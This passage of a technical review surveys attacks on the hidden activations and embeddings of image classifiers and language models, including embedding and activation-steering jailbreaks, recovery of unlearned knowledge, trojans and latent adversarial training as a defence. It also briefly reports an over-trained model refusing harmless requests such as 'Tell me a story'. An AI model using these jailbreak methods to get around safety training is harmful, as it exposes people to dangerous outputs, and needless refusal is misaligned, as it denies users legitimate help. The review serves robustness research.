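Kumari and colleagues found that robustness mostly fell at deeper layers, while Zhang and colleagues found that it rose. The table shows how often PGD succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' test on a ResNet152 without a bottleneck.

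| Budget per number | Input | After first block | After third block | After fifth block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.006 | 96.9% | 90.5% | 76.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.009 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 92.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

Each row uses the same numerical budget for the hidden attack as for the input attack. But an input change usually grows as it passes through the network. Suppose changing the pixels by 0.003 moves some activations after the third block by 0.009. Zhang and colleagues' rule would still allow a direct attacker only 0.003 there, for a success rate of 43.1%, compared with 88.1% at the input. Kumari and colleagues' rule, with a constant of 1, would allow about 0.009, for a success rate of 92.9%. The choice of rule would therefore determine whether the hidden layer appears more or less robust than the input. Even under Zhang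 and colleagues' rule, a layer that resists attacks better than the input can fail almost completely. With a budget of 0.015, PGD after the third block succeeded on 98.5% of images.

The rules also explain much of the disagreement about depth. Kumari and colleagues' budget increases wherever input attacks cause larger displacements, while Zhang and colleagues' stays the same. The last block is an exception, where even five times the original budget changed only 7.3% of answers. This fits the partial recovery that Kumari and colleagues saw in their last layers.

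Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to support their result, but it does not establish which budget is fair. They measure distortion as I(X;Y|T), the information about the correct label Y that the input X contains and the hidden representation T lacks. The theorem assumes that this quantity is the same for both attacks. For a hidden attack it covers all the lost information about the label, but for an input attack it leaves out any information lost when the image was altered. The conclusion that the input attack destroys at least as much information follows almost directly from this assumption. The proof does not show that equal changes to pixels and activations cause equal distortion by this measure.

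A test of the theory on a small MNIST network gave the input and hidden attacks numerically equal budgets. At a budget of 0.1, the input attack reduced accuracy to 1.2% and the hidden attack to 20.6%. All five methods of estimating the hidden layer's information about the label gave a higher value under the hidden attack than under the input attack. The estimates for the input attack ranged from 0.45 to 8.61, although with ten classes the true value cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. The methods that exceeded this limit give upper bounds, so their estimates are valid but too loose to indicate much about the actual amount of information.

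Adversarial training does not explain the disagreement either. Zhang and colleagues tested two adversarially trained ResNet50s with a budget of 0.003, and hidden attacks succeeded less often than input attacks. They used PGD, two gradient-free attacks, and a stronger adaptive attack. The adaptive attack takes 100 steps, compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes, and rewards displacement before the last block. On an ordinary ResNet50 without a bottleneck, it succeeded on every image, whether it perturbed the input or the hidden layer. On the two adversarially trained networks, it succeeded on 97.4% and 99.6% of images at the input, but on 28.3% and 8.5% at the hidden layer.

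The figures for the input should be treated with caution. A budget of 0.003 is smaller than one of the 255 steps in the colour scale, and standard PGD had succeeded on only 7.9% and 14.6% of images. A better attack rarely makes that much difference to a network with sound adversarial training. When Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model trained with FastAT, one of the same two methods, its accuracy under AutoAttack was less than three points below the reported figure.

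Adversarial training affects how easily a hidden layer can appear more vulnerable than the input. Input attacks on an ordinary classifier often succeed nearly every time, so an attack on a hidden layer can do little better. Kumari and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier still classified 47% of images correctly under an input attack, which left plenty of room for a hidden-layer attack to succeed more often.

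### No common unit for pixels and activations

Neither rule is the correct one, because no conversion rate exists between pixels and activations. The size of a change depends on the norm and on how many numbers the layer holds. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (Steinberg and Munro, 2022) examined a CIFAR-10 network in which the input has 3,072 numbers, an early layer has 65,536, and a late one has 512. A change of 0.01 in every number has an ℓ2 length of 0.55 at the input, 2.56 at the early layer and 0.23 at the late one. Two attacks with equal ℓ∞ budgets can therefore have very different ℓ2 budgets.

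Activations also have no fixed scale. The two-number network could use h(x) = (10x, 10x) and g(a, b) = 0.6a − 0.5b and would still compute f(x) = x. At x = 1, the shortest hidden change that brings the output to zero would then have length 1.28 instead of 0.128. A hidden change limited to length 0.5 can therefore bring the original network's output to zero but not the rescaled network's, even though the two give identical outputs for every input. Pixel values cannot be rescaled this way because the image format fixes their range.

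Kumari and colleagues' rule corrects for this kind of rescaling, since the displacement that input attacks cause also becomes ten times larger, but it does not correct for rescaling a single neuron. Suppose that only a is ten times larger, so that h(x) = (10x, x) and g(a, b) = 0.6a − 5b. An input change of 0.5 now moves a by 5 and b by 0.5. Under the rule, the larger figure sets the budget, so a direct attacker can move both by 5. The attacker needs 18% of the budget to bring the output to zero in the original network but only 3.6% in this one, although the function from input to output is the same.

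Steinberg and Munro instead divide the displacement at each layer by the average distance between the representations of two test images at that layer. A value of 0.5 means that an attack moved an image's representation by half that average distance. They applied three input attacks to a ResNet-18 and measured the effect at ten points, from the input to the final prediction. The relative displacement mostly grew with depth, but it fell at the layer that computes the class scores. This supports the view that a fixed budget for hidden perturbations shrinks relative to the displacement that input attacks cause as the perturbed layer gets deeper.

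The amount of growth depended on the attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, succeeded on every image but moved the intermediate representations least. A perturbation budget for hidden layers based on this attack would therefore be tighter than one based on either of the other two.

Dividing the perturbation size by the typical distance between images makes layers easier to compare. But this measure, like knowledge continuity, uses only states that inputs produce, so it does not show how sensitive the rest of the network is to other changes. A success rate at a hidden layer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the layer, the norm and the rule used to set the budget.

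## Experiments that perturb the activations of language models

An attacker who wants to change a prompt has to swap whole tokens. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move a token's embedding, but there is usually no token at the resulting point, so the attacker has to try substitutions one after another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens offers about 4 × 10³⁷ ways to fill eight positions, too many to search. An attacker who can write directly to embeddings or later activations can take gradient steps instead, so direct access helps attacks on text more than attacks on images.

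Some newer models do part of their reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these models were generally less robust than models that reason in text, though the study's attacks changed only the input.

### How much text one activation vector controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's output an attacker can dictate through its activations. The attack adds a perturbation to the embeddings of the first a tokens of a context and leaves everything else alone. Context and target were both random tokens, so the model had no reason to produce the target by itself. Fort allowed 300 gradient steps per attempt and counted a success only if the model's most likely continuation matched the target token for token.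 Longer targets failed more often. The length at which half the attempts succeeded, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

t_max = κ · a

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can control by changing one token's activations. Fort estimated it for eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the table, d is the number of values in one activation vector.

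| Model | d | κ | d/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |

The last column gives the number of activation values the attacker needs for each output token. Fort gives a range of about 16 to 25, which roughly fits the Pythia family. For the other three models, the number is 26 to 48.

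The law also held when Fort weakened the attacker. In some runs the attacker controlled only a random fraction f of the values in each vector. In others, a single perturbation had to produce n different targets in n different contexts. The law then becomes

t_max = κ · f · a / n

On Pythia-1.4B, halving f had about the same effect as doubling n. The distance between the altered activations and the target mattered little. In Pythia-70M, putting 100 tokens of unrelated text between them made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens between them, one altered vector still determined about eight output tokens.

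### Counting dimensions and bits

Fort's explanation for these results is that a network is easy to attack when the attacker controls many more dimensions than it takes to specify the output. An ImageNet classifier, for example, takes in 150,528 colour values and assigns one of 1,000 classes, which takes only about ten bits to specify. Language models allow a sharper test because the experimenter can choose how long the output is.

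Fort compared activation attacks with token substitution on Pythia-70M. Changing one token's activations can determine 24.2 output tokens, which works out to about 21 of the vector's 512 values per output token. For token substitution, Fort went through the context one position at a time, tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the best one. Forcing one output token this way took about eight input tokens on average. The activation attack therefore controlled about 200 times as many output tokens per token attacked.

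Comparing in bits removes most of this difference. Each activation value has 16 bits, so 21.2 values amount to 339 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 50,304 carries 15.6 bits.

- Activation attack: 339 / 15.6 ≈ 21.7 bits controlled for each bit of output
- Token substitution: 8.3 × 15.6 / 15.6 = 8.3 bits controlled for each bit of output

Fort writes in the introduction that the two are within a factor of two, but the measured gap is 2.6. That is still small compared with the raw difference of 200, and it supports the view that activation attacks are stronger mainly because they give the attacker more to control.

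The agreement depends partly on Fort's choice to count all 16 bits of every value, although a model may not respond to the least significant ones. If only about six bits mattered, the two attacks would be equally efficient. A better token search might need fewer than eight tokens, which would widen the gap again. Fort made this comparison on only one small model.

An attacker with 2¹⁰⁰ possible perturbations can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ different outputs, so it cannot force most targets that take more than 100 bits to specify. The models in the table need 15 to 49 times as many bits as this counting argument requires. Counting does not explain the size of that margin, so training or design must account for the rest. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B, for example, have activation vectors of the same length, yet one vector controls three times as many output tokens in Pythia-1.4B.

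A later experiment also suggests that training affects robustness. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) tested embedding attacks while varying the share of dimensions the attacker controlled, from 1/32 to all of them. Their specially trained version of Gemma 2 9B blocked more attacks when the attacker controlled every dimension than the comparison models did when the attacker controlled 1/32 of them. Under Fort's law, increasing this share, f, from 1/32 to 1 would increase the attacker's reach 32-fold.

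Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation and left size-limited attacks to later work. The law therefore measures how much control is available somewhere in activation space, but not how far from a normal state an attacker has to go to get it.

### Embedding attacks on safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak, which gets a model to answer one anyway, requires much less control than forcing it to output a given string of random tokens, because the model can already write fluent answers and only has to start one. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, optimised the prompt's embeddings until Llama-2-7B-chat began to comply. This worked for every request in their test set and took 8.8 passes through the model on average. The altered embeddings matched no words, so an attacker could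 not type them into a text interface. They also did not carry over directly to other models, since each has its own embedding space.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) extended the attack to Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and the safety classifier LlamaGuard-7B. This time they left the request unchanged and appended one to 20 optimised vectors. Vectors optimised separately for each request succeeded on 100% of requests for every model, except that a single vector reached 99.4% on Vicuna. One shared set of vectors, optimised on half of the requests, also succeeded on nearly all of the other half.

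In these figures, a request counts as broken if any step of the optimisation produced a successful reply. Judging only the first reply that began to comply gave a success rate of 68.5% for Llama 2. The main test looked only for common refusal phrases, so it could count a useless answer as a success. A separate classifier did rate the attacked replies as significantly more toxic for three of the four models. The attacked replies were no less fluent than normal ones.

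The attack needed about nine steps per request, and Schwinn and colleagues reported that it was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on tokens. They also compared it with fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its safety training. Fifty iterations of fine-tuning gave a success rate of 88.8% on unseen requests. The shared vectors matched this after 30 iterations, reached 93.6% after 90 and needed much less memory.

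Anyone who can run this attack on a downloaded model can also fine-tune the model, so the attack saves them effort but doesn't let them do anything they couldn't already do. It gives outsiders a new ability only when a system accepts embeddings from outside and keeps its weights closed.

The 2024 attack left the embeddings of the request unchanged to avoid the risk of spoiling the model's output. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that an attack can alter the embeddings of the prompt's tokens without destroying the prompt's meaning or spoiling the output.

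### Recovering facts from models trained to forget

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned model 3.6%. With appended vectors, the unlearned model answered up to 30.9% of the questions correctly at least once.

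An attack this strong could in principle put an answer into the model instead of drawing one out, since one vector in Fort's experiments could dictate dozens of arbitrary tokens. That is unlikely here because the text that the attack optimised for did not contain the answers, and vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions still gave 28.6% on the rest. Some of the knowledge must therefore have survived the unlearning.

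The comparison with the original model makes the attack look stronger than it was, however, because the original had one try at each question and the attack had many. Repeated sampling was a strong attack even without any perturbation. Drawing 100 answers per question from the unlearned model, with more randomness than usual, produced a correct answer for 27.8% of questions. Combining repeated sampling with perturbation raised this to 38.2%. The best result with 20 appended vectors was 25.5%, compared with 30.9% for one, a drop that Schwinn and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

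The same weakness appeared on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that a model first learns and then unlearns. Word overlap between the answers and the correct ones, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.26 to 0.28 for ordinary questions and rose to between 0.49 and 0.54 under the attacks.

### Random noise on the prompt's embeddings

The attacks described so far use gradients to compute a direction. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) uses random noise instead. The researchers added independent noise to every embedding in the prompt, let the model reply, and repeated this with fresh noise until it complied. They tested six open models on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. A language model labelled the replies as safe or unsafe, and the researchers checked every reply labelled unsafe.

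| Model | Broken without noise, 20 runs | Broken with noise, 20 runs | Average runs to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 93% | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 100% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 100% | 1.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 1.6 |

Dubey and colleagues report a 100% success rate for all six models, but the last seven requests on Qwen2.5-1.5B took up to 160 runs. The five competing attacks had 20 runs each, and three of them did slightly better on Qwen than noise did with 20 runs, at 94–96%. Two of the models hardly refused anything even without an attack. The important results are those for Llama, Phi and Qwen, where 20 ordinary runs rarely produced an unsafe reply and noise nearly always did.

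The length of the noise ranged from 6% to 240% of the length of the prompt's embeddings, and for three models it was more than twice as long as the embeddings. SmolLM3-3B complied with 97% of the requests even though its noise was the smallest, at 6%. Dubey and colleagues chose the noise level for each model by trying several on a sample of requests. Too much noise made the replies degenerate into loops or nonsense. They find it remarkable that models still understood the requests under changes of this size, and leave the reason to future work.

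### The Activation Steering Attack

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved the perturbation from the embeddings to the layers inside the model. Their Activation Steering Attack (ASA) adds a vector to the hidden state at one layer each time the model generates a token. They tested it on 12 open models, trying each of 100 harmful requests once per layer, for a total of 43,200 attempts. Another language model judged the replies.

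The basic version of the attack perturbs the model's activations with a random vector. A stronger version takes its direction from the gradient of a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to comply. The results include two success rates. The first is the share of requests for which the attack worked at at least one layer, and the second is the rate at the single most vulnerable layer.

| Model | Random, any layer | Random, best layer | Gradient, any layer | Gradient, best layer |
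|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 55% | 100% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 45% | 100% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 69% | 99% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% | 41% | 99% | 82% |

The two Instruct models, which have had safety training, rarely complied without the attack. Under random perturbation, they complied nearly as often as the base models, at least on the any-layer measure. Gu and colleagues conclude that safety training changes what a model outputs without making its internal states stable, so "minor latent shifts" bring back the suppressed behaviour.

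It is doubtful that the shifts are minor. ASA rescales the random vector δ to match the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the hidden state h:

δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

A vector of d values with mean μ and standard deviation σ has length √(d(μ² + σ²)). The perturbation δ′ has the same mean and standard deviation as the hidden state, so it is exactly as long. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any given one. If the mean is close to zero, adding δ′ therefore makes the hidden state about 1.4 times as long and turns it by about 45 degrees.

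Rescaling the perturbation to match the scale of each layer kept the text coherent. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average perplexity of the replies, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was 886 without an attack, 702 with a rescaled perturbation, and more than 600,000 when Gu and colleagues left out the rescaling. However, rescaling does not make the perturbation small compared with the hidden state.

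The any-layer figure has a different problem, which is that each request gets 28 attempts, one at each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. If the attempts were independent and each had a 7.6% chance of success, 89% of requests would break at least once. The real attempts were not independent, since many requests broke at several layers. The best single layer had a success rate of 45%, which is more informative than the any-layer figure but is still the highest of 28 results. The best-layer rate also varies with the random vector, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it was 42%, 56% and 65% for three random seeds.

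Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The judge agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of 100 replies. If it wrongly marked 5% of safe replies as unsafe, independently at each layer, 76% of requests would appear broken at least once over 28 layers even if every reply were safe. The low rates without an attack suggest that the judge seldom made this mistake on plain refusals, but perturbed replies may be harder to label.

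Gu and colleagues collected 4,862 successful attacks on eight models into a benchmark, ASABench. They included a case only if the judge confirmed that the original reply was safe and the perturbed one unsafe. The benchmark records the attack's success rate at the most vulnerable layer and at neighbouring layers, to distinguish a single weak layer from a weak region. They used 60% of the cases for layer-wise adversarial patch training, which defends a model by fine-tuning it under similar perturbations, and kept the rest for testing. Because the benchmark contains only successful attacks, a score on it does not estimate how often ASA succeeds on harmful requests in general.

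### Direction and location

The gradient version of ASA doubled the best-layer rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without using a longer vector. *Genesis Steering* (2026) confirmed that direction matters by steering the same model on 100 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. The model complied with 11% of them without steering, and with 10–18% when pushed along a random direction at one layer. Directions learned from data raised compliance above 80%. The strongest random push made about a fifth of the replies degenerate, so it was large enough to have an effect.

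By contrast, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) started with a successful attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and tried to restore refusal. Adding the model's own refusal state to its activations during the first half of the reply brought the refusal rate back to 69% on Phi-3-mini. With a random vector of the same length, the rate was only 2%.

Results for random perturbations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct therefore differ enormously.

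| Perturbation | Requests broken | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| New noise on every prompt embedding | 100% | Any of 20 runs |
| Activation Steering Attack, random | 96% | Any of 32 layers |
| Activation Steering Attack, random | 41% | Most vulnerable layer |
| One random direction at one layer | 10–18% | That layer only |

The number of attempts explains part of the spread, but not the result for noisy embeddings, where the first success came after an average of 1.8 runs. The tests also used different requests, judges and perturbation sizes. One possible explanation is that noise on every token blurs the wording enough that the model fails to recognise a harmful request but can still answer it. None of these experiments tests that idea.

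*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that steering in a random direction raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the setting. The conference version reports 1–13%. These figures are a better guide to the effect of a single random perturbation of the activations than the 89–99% that ASA reaches when the attacker can choose among all layers.

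Where a perturbation is applied can matter more than its size. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied RWKV-6, a language model that uses a recurrent design instead of attention. An existing attack succeeded on 47.5% of requests. Perturbing the residual stream by four times its own length left this rate unchanged, whether the perturbation followed the model's refusal direction or a random one. But at the outputs of the sub-blocks, before the model adds them to the residual stream, perturbations of a fraction of the activation's length had an effect. A limit on hidden perturbations stated as a percentage of the activation's length can therefore be harmless at one point in a model and damaging at another.

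### Steering vectors that operators add

An operator's own use of activation steering can weaken a model's safety training, even if no attacker touches the hidden layers. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examined steering vectors learned from harmless data for purposes such as making a model more compliant or having it output a fixed data format. The vectors weakened refusals and made ordinary text jailbreaks substantially more successful.

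*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured how steering changes the success rate of simple text attacks on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the behaviour the vector targeted, steering raised the rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 4% of harmful requests without steering. A vector meant to increase self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding simple text attacks raised it to 80%.

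The attacker in these tests sends text prompts and has no access to activations, but steering changes the hidden states that the model's later layers receive for the same prompt. A safety test of the original model therefore provides little evidence about the steered one, and operators would have to repeat the test with the steering vector in place.

The damage from steering seems avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* traces it to a single direction within the steering vector that contributes little to the intended effect. Removing that direction restored the model's safety and only slightly weakened the steering.

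## Trials of training against hidden perturbations

In 2024, researchers began applying latent adversarial training (LAT) to large language models. Kumari and colleagues had already used it on image classifiers. A model trained this way can be tested in two quite different ways, with new inputs or with new changes to its hidden states.

### One training step

Ordinary adversarial training and LAT differ only in where the perturbation enters the network:

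Ordinary: min over weights of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(h(x + δ)), y) ]

Latent: min over weights of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε′ of loss(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

In the two-number network from the theory sections, h(x) = (x, x) and g(a, b) = 6a − 5b. At x = 1 with a hidden budget of 0.2, the worst δ is about (−0.15, 0.13), which lowers the output from 1 to −0.56. Changing the weights of g from 6 and −5 to 0.5 and 0.5 reduces this weakness. The network still computes f(x) = x, but the same budget now lowers the output only to 0.86. Ordinary adversarial training does not favour this change, because the two networks respond identically to every input.

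Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe a typical training step for a language model in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. The attacker adds perturbations to the embeddings and to the hidden states at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. It takes 16 PGD steps within an ℓ2 ball of radius 6, with the model's weights fixed, to make an unwanted reply more likely. The trainer then holds these perturbations fixed and updates the weights four times to make the wanted reply more likely. The next training step repeats this with a fresh batch.

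The method began as a way to regularise image classifiers. Casper and colleagues report that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested layer-wise adversarial training on ImageNet in 2018, when most related work was on a smaller scale. Kumari and colleagues followed in 2019, and COLT added a verifier in 2020. Early work on language mostly perturbed the word embeddings of small models such as BERT. Casper and colleagues instead perturbed the residual stream of models with up to seven billion parameters.

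### Trojans and unfamiliar attacks

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in each model, then trained it further on clean data with one of three methods: LAT, ordinary adversarial training, or random noise added at the hidden layer with the same norm as the LAT perturbations. For text models, ordinary adversarial training perturbed the embeddings.

In the image trial, a ResNet-50 classifier received eight trojans. Small patches pasted onto photographs triggered four of them, and features that occur naturally in some photographs triggered the other four. The researchers trained the classifier for one pass through the clean ImageNet training data, then tested it on the triggers and on 18 kinds of image attack that the training had not used.

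To compare the methods' trade-offs, the researchers plotted each saved version of a model by its change in clean accuracy and its change in robustness. The Pareto frontier consists of the versions that no other version beats on both. On images, LAT produced every version on the frontier. Its improvement in the area under this frontier was 68% larger than that of ordinary adversarial training for both the unfamiliar attacks and the patch trojans, and 1.5% larger for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare improvements in area, not numbers of correctly classified images.

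The set-up also favoured LAT, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one that gave high clean and robust performance, whereas adversarial training on inputs has no layer to choose. They acknowledge that LAT is less predictable and takes more effort to configure.

The gains were very small on text. The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and planted each trojan by repeating one mislabelled example 250 times. On adversarial texts written by people, LAT at the third of 24 layers improved the area by 1.1% more than embedding training did, and on the trojans by 1.0% more. LAT did best among versions that balanced clean and robust performance, but other points on the frontier came from embedding training and random noise.

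The third trial used Llama-2-7b-chat with eight trojans, each of which made the model answer a keyword with a nonsensical string. LAT removed these trojans better than embedding training when the clean data came from Anthropic's collection of preferred replies, but worse when it came from BeaverTails, a set of harmless and harmful replies. With some settings and stopping times, all three methods strengthened a trojan, even though the training data did not contain its trigger. A developer who does not know the trigger has no direct way to notice this.

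Casper and colleagues excluded attackers with access to the hidden states, so even the clear success on images is no evidence of how the classifier would respond to altered activations.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

The attacker in those trials was untargeted, meaning that it pushed the model away from the right answer in any direction that raised the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal:

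minimise loss(g(h(x) + δ), harmful reply) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε′

The trainer then makes a refusal more likely, and the harmful reply less likely, while the perturbation δ is applied. The attacker may perturb only the prompt's positions. Perturbing four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than perturbing one. A model trained against an untargeted attacker did about as well as one trained against a targeted attacker on some jailbreaks, and much worse on others.

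The Llama-3-8B trial added attacks on the embeddings and four hidden layers to refusal training, which uses harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows how often six text attacks succeeded. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, and AutoPrompt does a similar search. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant reply, and the many-shot attack puts a long series of compliant examples before the request.

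| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The training only slightly reduced the model's usefulness on the measures that Sheshadri and colleagues chose. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. The attack success rates may be too high, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. Still, the researchers could get past the model's safeguards with handwritten prompts, for example by presenting a dangerous request as a question about history.

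This table does not separate the effect of the hidden layers from that of the embeddings, since the third model was trained against perturbations to both. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the researchers also tested embedding training alone, and adding LAT improved robustness on average. They also compared the version with LAT to R2D2, an earlier method that trains on suffixes found by GCG. The LAT version did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

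Sheshadri and colleagues got more consistent results on trojans than Casper and colleagues did. They took five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger for harmful replies. They trained the models to prefer harmless replies, with and without LAT, and scored the models' replies with a reward model that gives safe replies higher scores. For the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", training without LAT left the score at −4.3, and LAT raised it to 2.5. For "ILoveAppleJuice", LAT raised the score from −4.3 to 0.0.

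The same two LAT models scored about 4 without the trigger, so the triggers still had an effect, and a large one in the second case. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem of hidden behaviour that survives safety training, but their evidence covers only the case where the trainer knows roughly what the trojan will do, though not what triggers it. The trainer used that knowledge to supply harmful text of the same kind as the attacker's target. If the trainer did not suspect the trojan's effect, they would not know to supply such a target.

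LAT also helped with unlearning. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics, lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 43.2% to 28.4%. Adding LAT lowered it to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. But much of the knowledge was still easy to restore. After up to 20 rounds of retraining on the same two examples, models unlearned without LAT regained on average 74.7% of the lost performance on biology and cybersecurity, and those unlearned with LAT regained 59.9%. This attack changes the weights, so it doesn't measure resistance to new inputs or hidden perturbations.

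In a separate trial, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books, then tried to recover the knowledge with Spanish questions, jailbreak prompts, plot summaries and excerpts. LAT reduced how much they recovered in each case. These were all text attacks. A harder test would have been the embedding attack that Schwinn and colleagues used to recover facts from another model trained to forget the same books.

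### Training on perturbed embeddings

A variant that needs less compute perturbs only the embeddings. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) let the attacker move every token's embedding by 5–10% of the average embedding length, in ten gradient steps. Their method CAT (continuous adversarial training) adds ordinary conversations to the training data so that the model stays useful. A second version, CAPO, replaces that data with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour.

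R2D2 needs about 2,570 passes through the model to produce one adversarial example, while the continuous methods, CAT and CAPO, need 20. Over a whole training run, the continuous methods used at least 299 times fewer passes. One update took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes.

The robustness carried over to text attacks. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests to a Zephyr-7B model trained with R2D2 and on 10% of requests to one trained with CAT. PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B after CAT training, but no attack in the main test broke Phi-3-Mini after CAPO training. The test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Training Gemma with CAPO but without the perturbations did not make it more robust, which shows that the perturbations matter and not just the extra training.

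Xhonneux and colleagues also measured the loss of different versions of Gemma under the embedding attack and under GCG, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the two. They conclude that continuous attacks could substitute for token attacks when testing a model, using less compute. But the p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all from the same base model and training method. This is too little evidence to show that the substitute works for other models or for attacks such as PAIR.

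Their work also exposed a flaw in how researchers had measured usefulness. Common benchmarks leave out the chat template, the fixed markers that surround messages in a conversation, while safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on the benchmarks. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely. It likewise refused a command to give bomb-making instructions but agreed to a polite request for them. It had evidently learned to refuse commands with a certain grammar. CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless commands but were also sensitive to phrasing.

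### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

It is not obvious why training on slightly shifted embeddings should protect a model against adversarial text, because an attacker who swaps one token for another replaces the whole embedding, and the new one may lie far outside the ball of shifts used in training. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied this question in a model simple enough to solve.

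A prompt in this model is a list of N worked examples, each pairing a vector xᵢ with the number yᵢ = w · xᵢ. The rule w differs from prompt to prompt, and the model has to infer it to answer a final query. The model is a linear transformer, here a single attention layer without the usual softmax, and an embedding matrix W first turns each xᵢ into Wxᵢ. During training, an attacker moves each embedded example by up to ε. In the test, an attacker instead moves the last M examples by up to ρ before the embedding, which represents an adversarial suffix.

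Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under the test attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σ's are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. A larger training radius ε makes the first term smaller, so training against changes after the embedding improves the guarantee against changes before it.

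Their formula for the trained model shows how this happens. Suppose each xᵢ is a single number with variance 1, the prompt is long, and the embedding multiplies by s. The model's answer is then approximately

true answer · s² / (s² + ε²)

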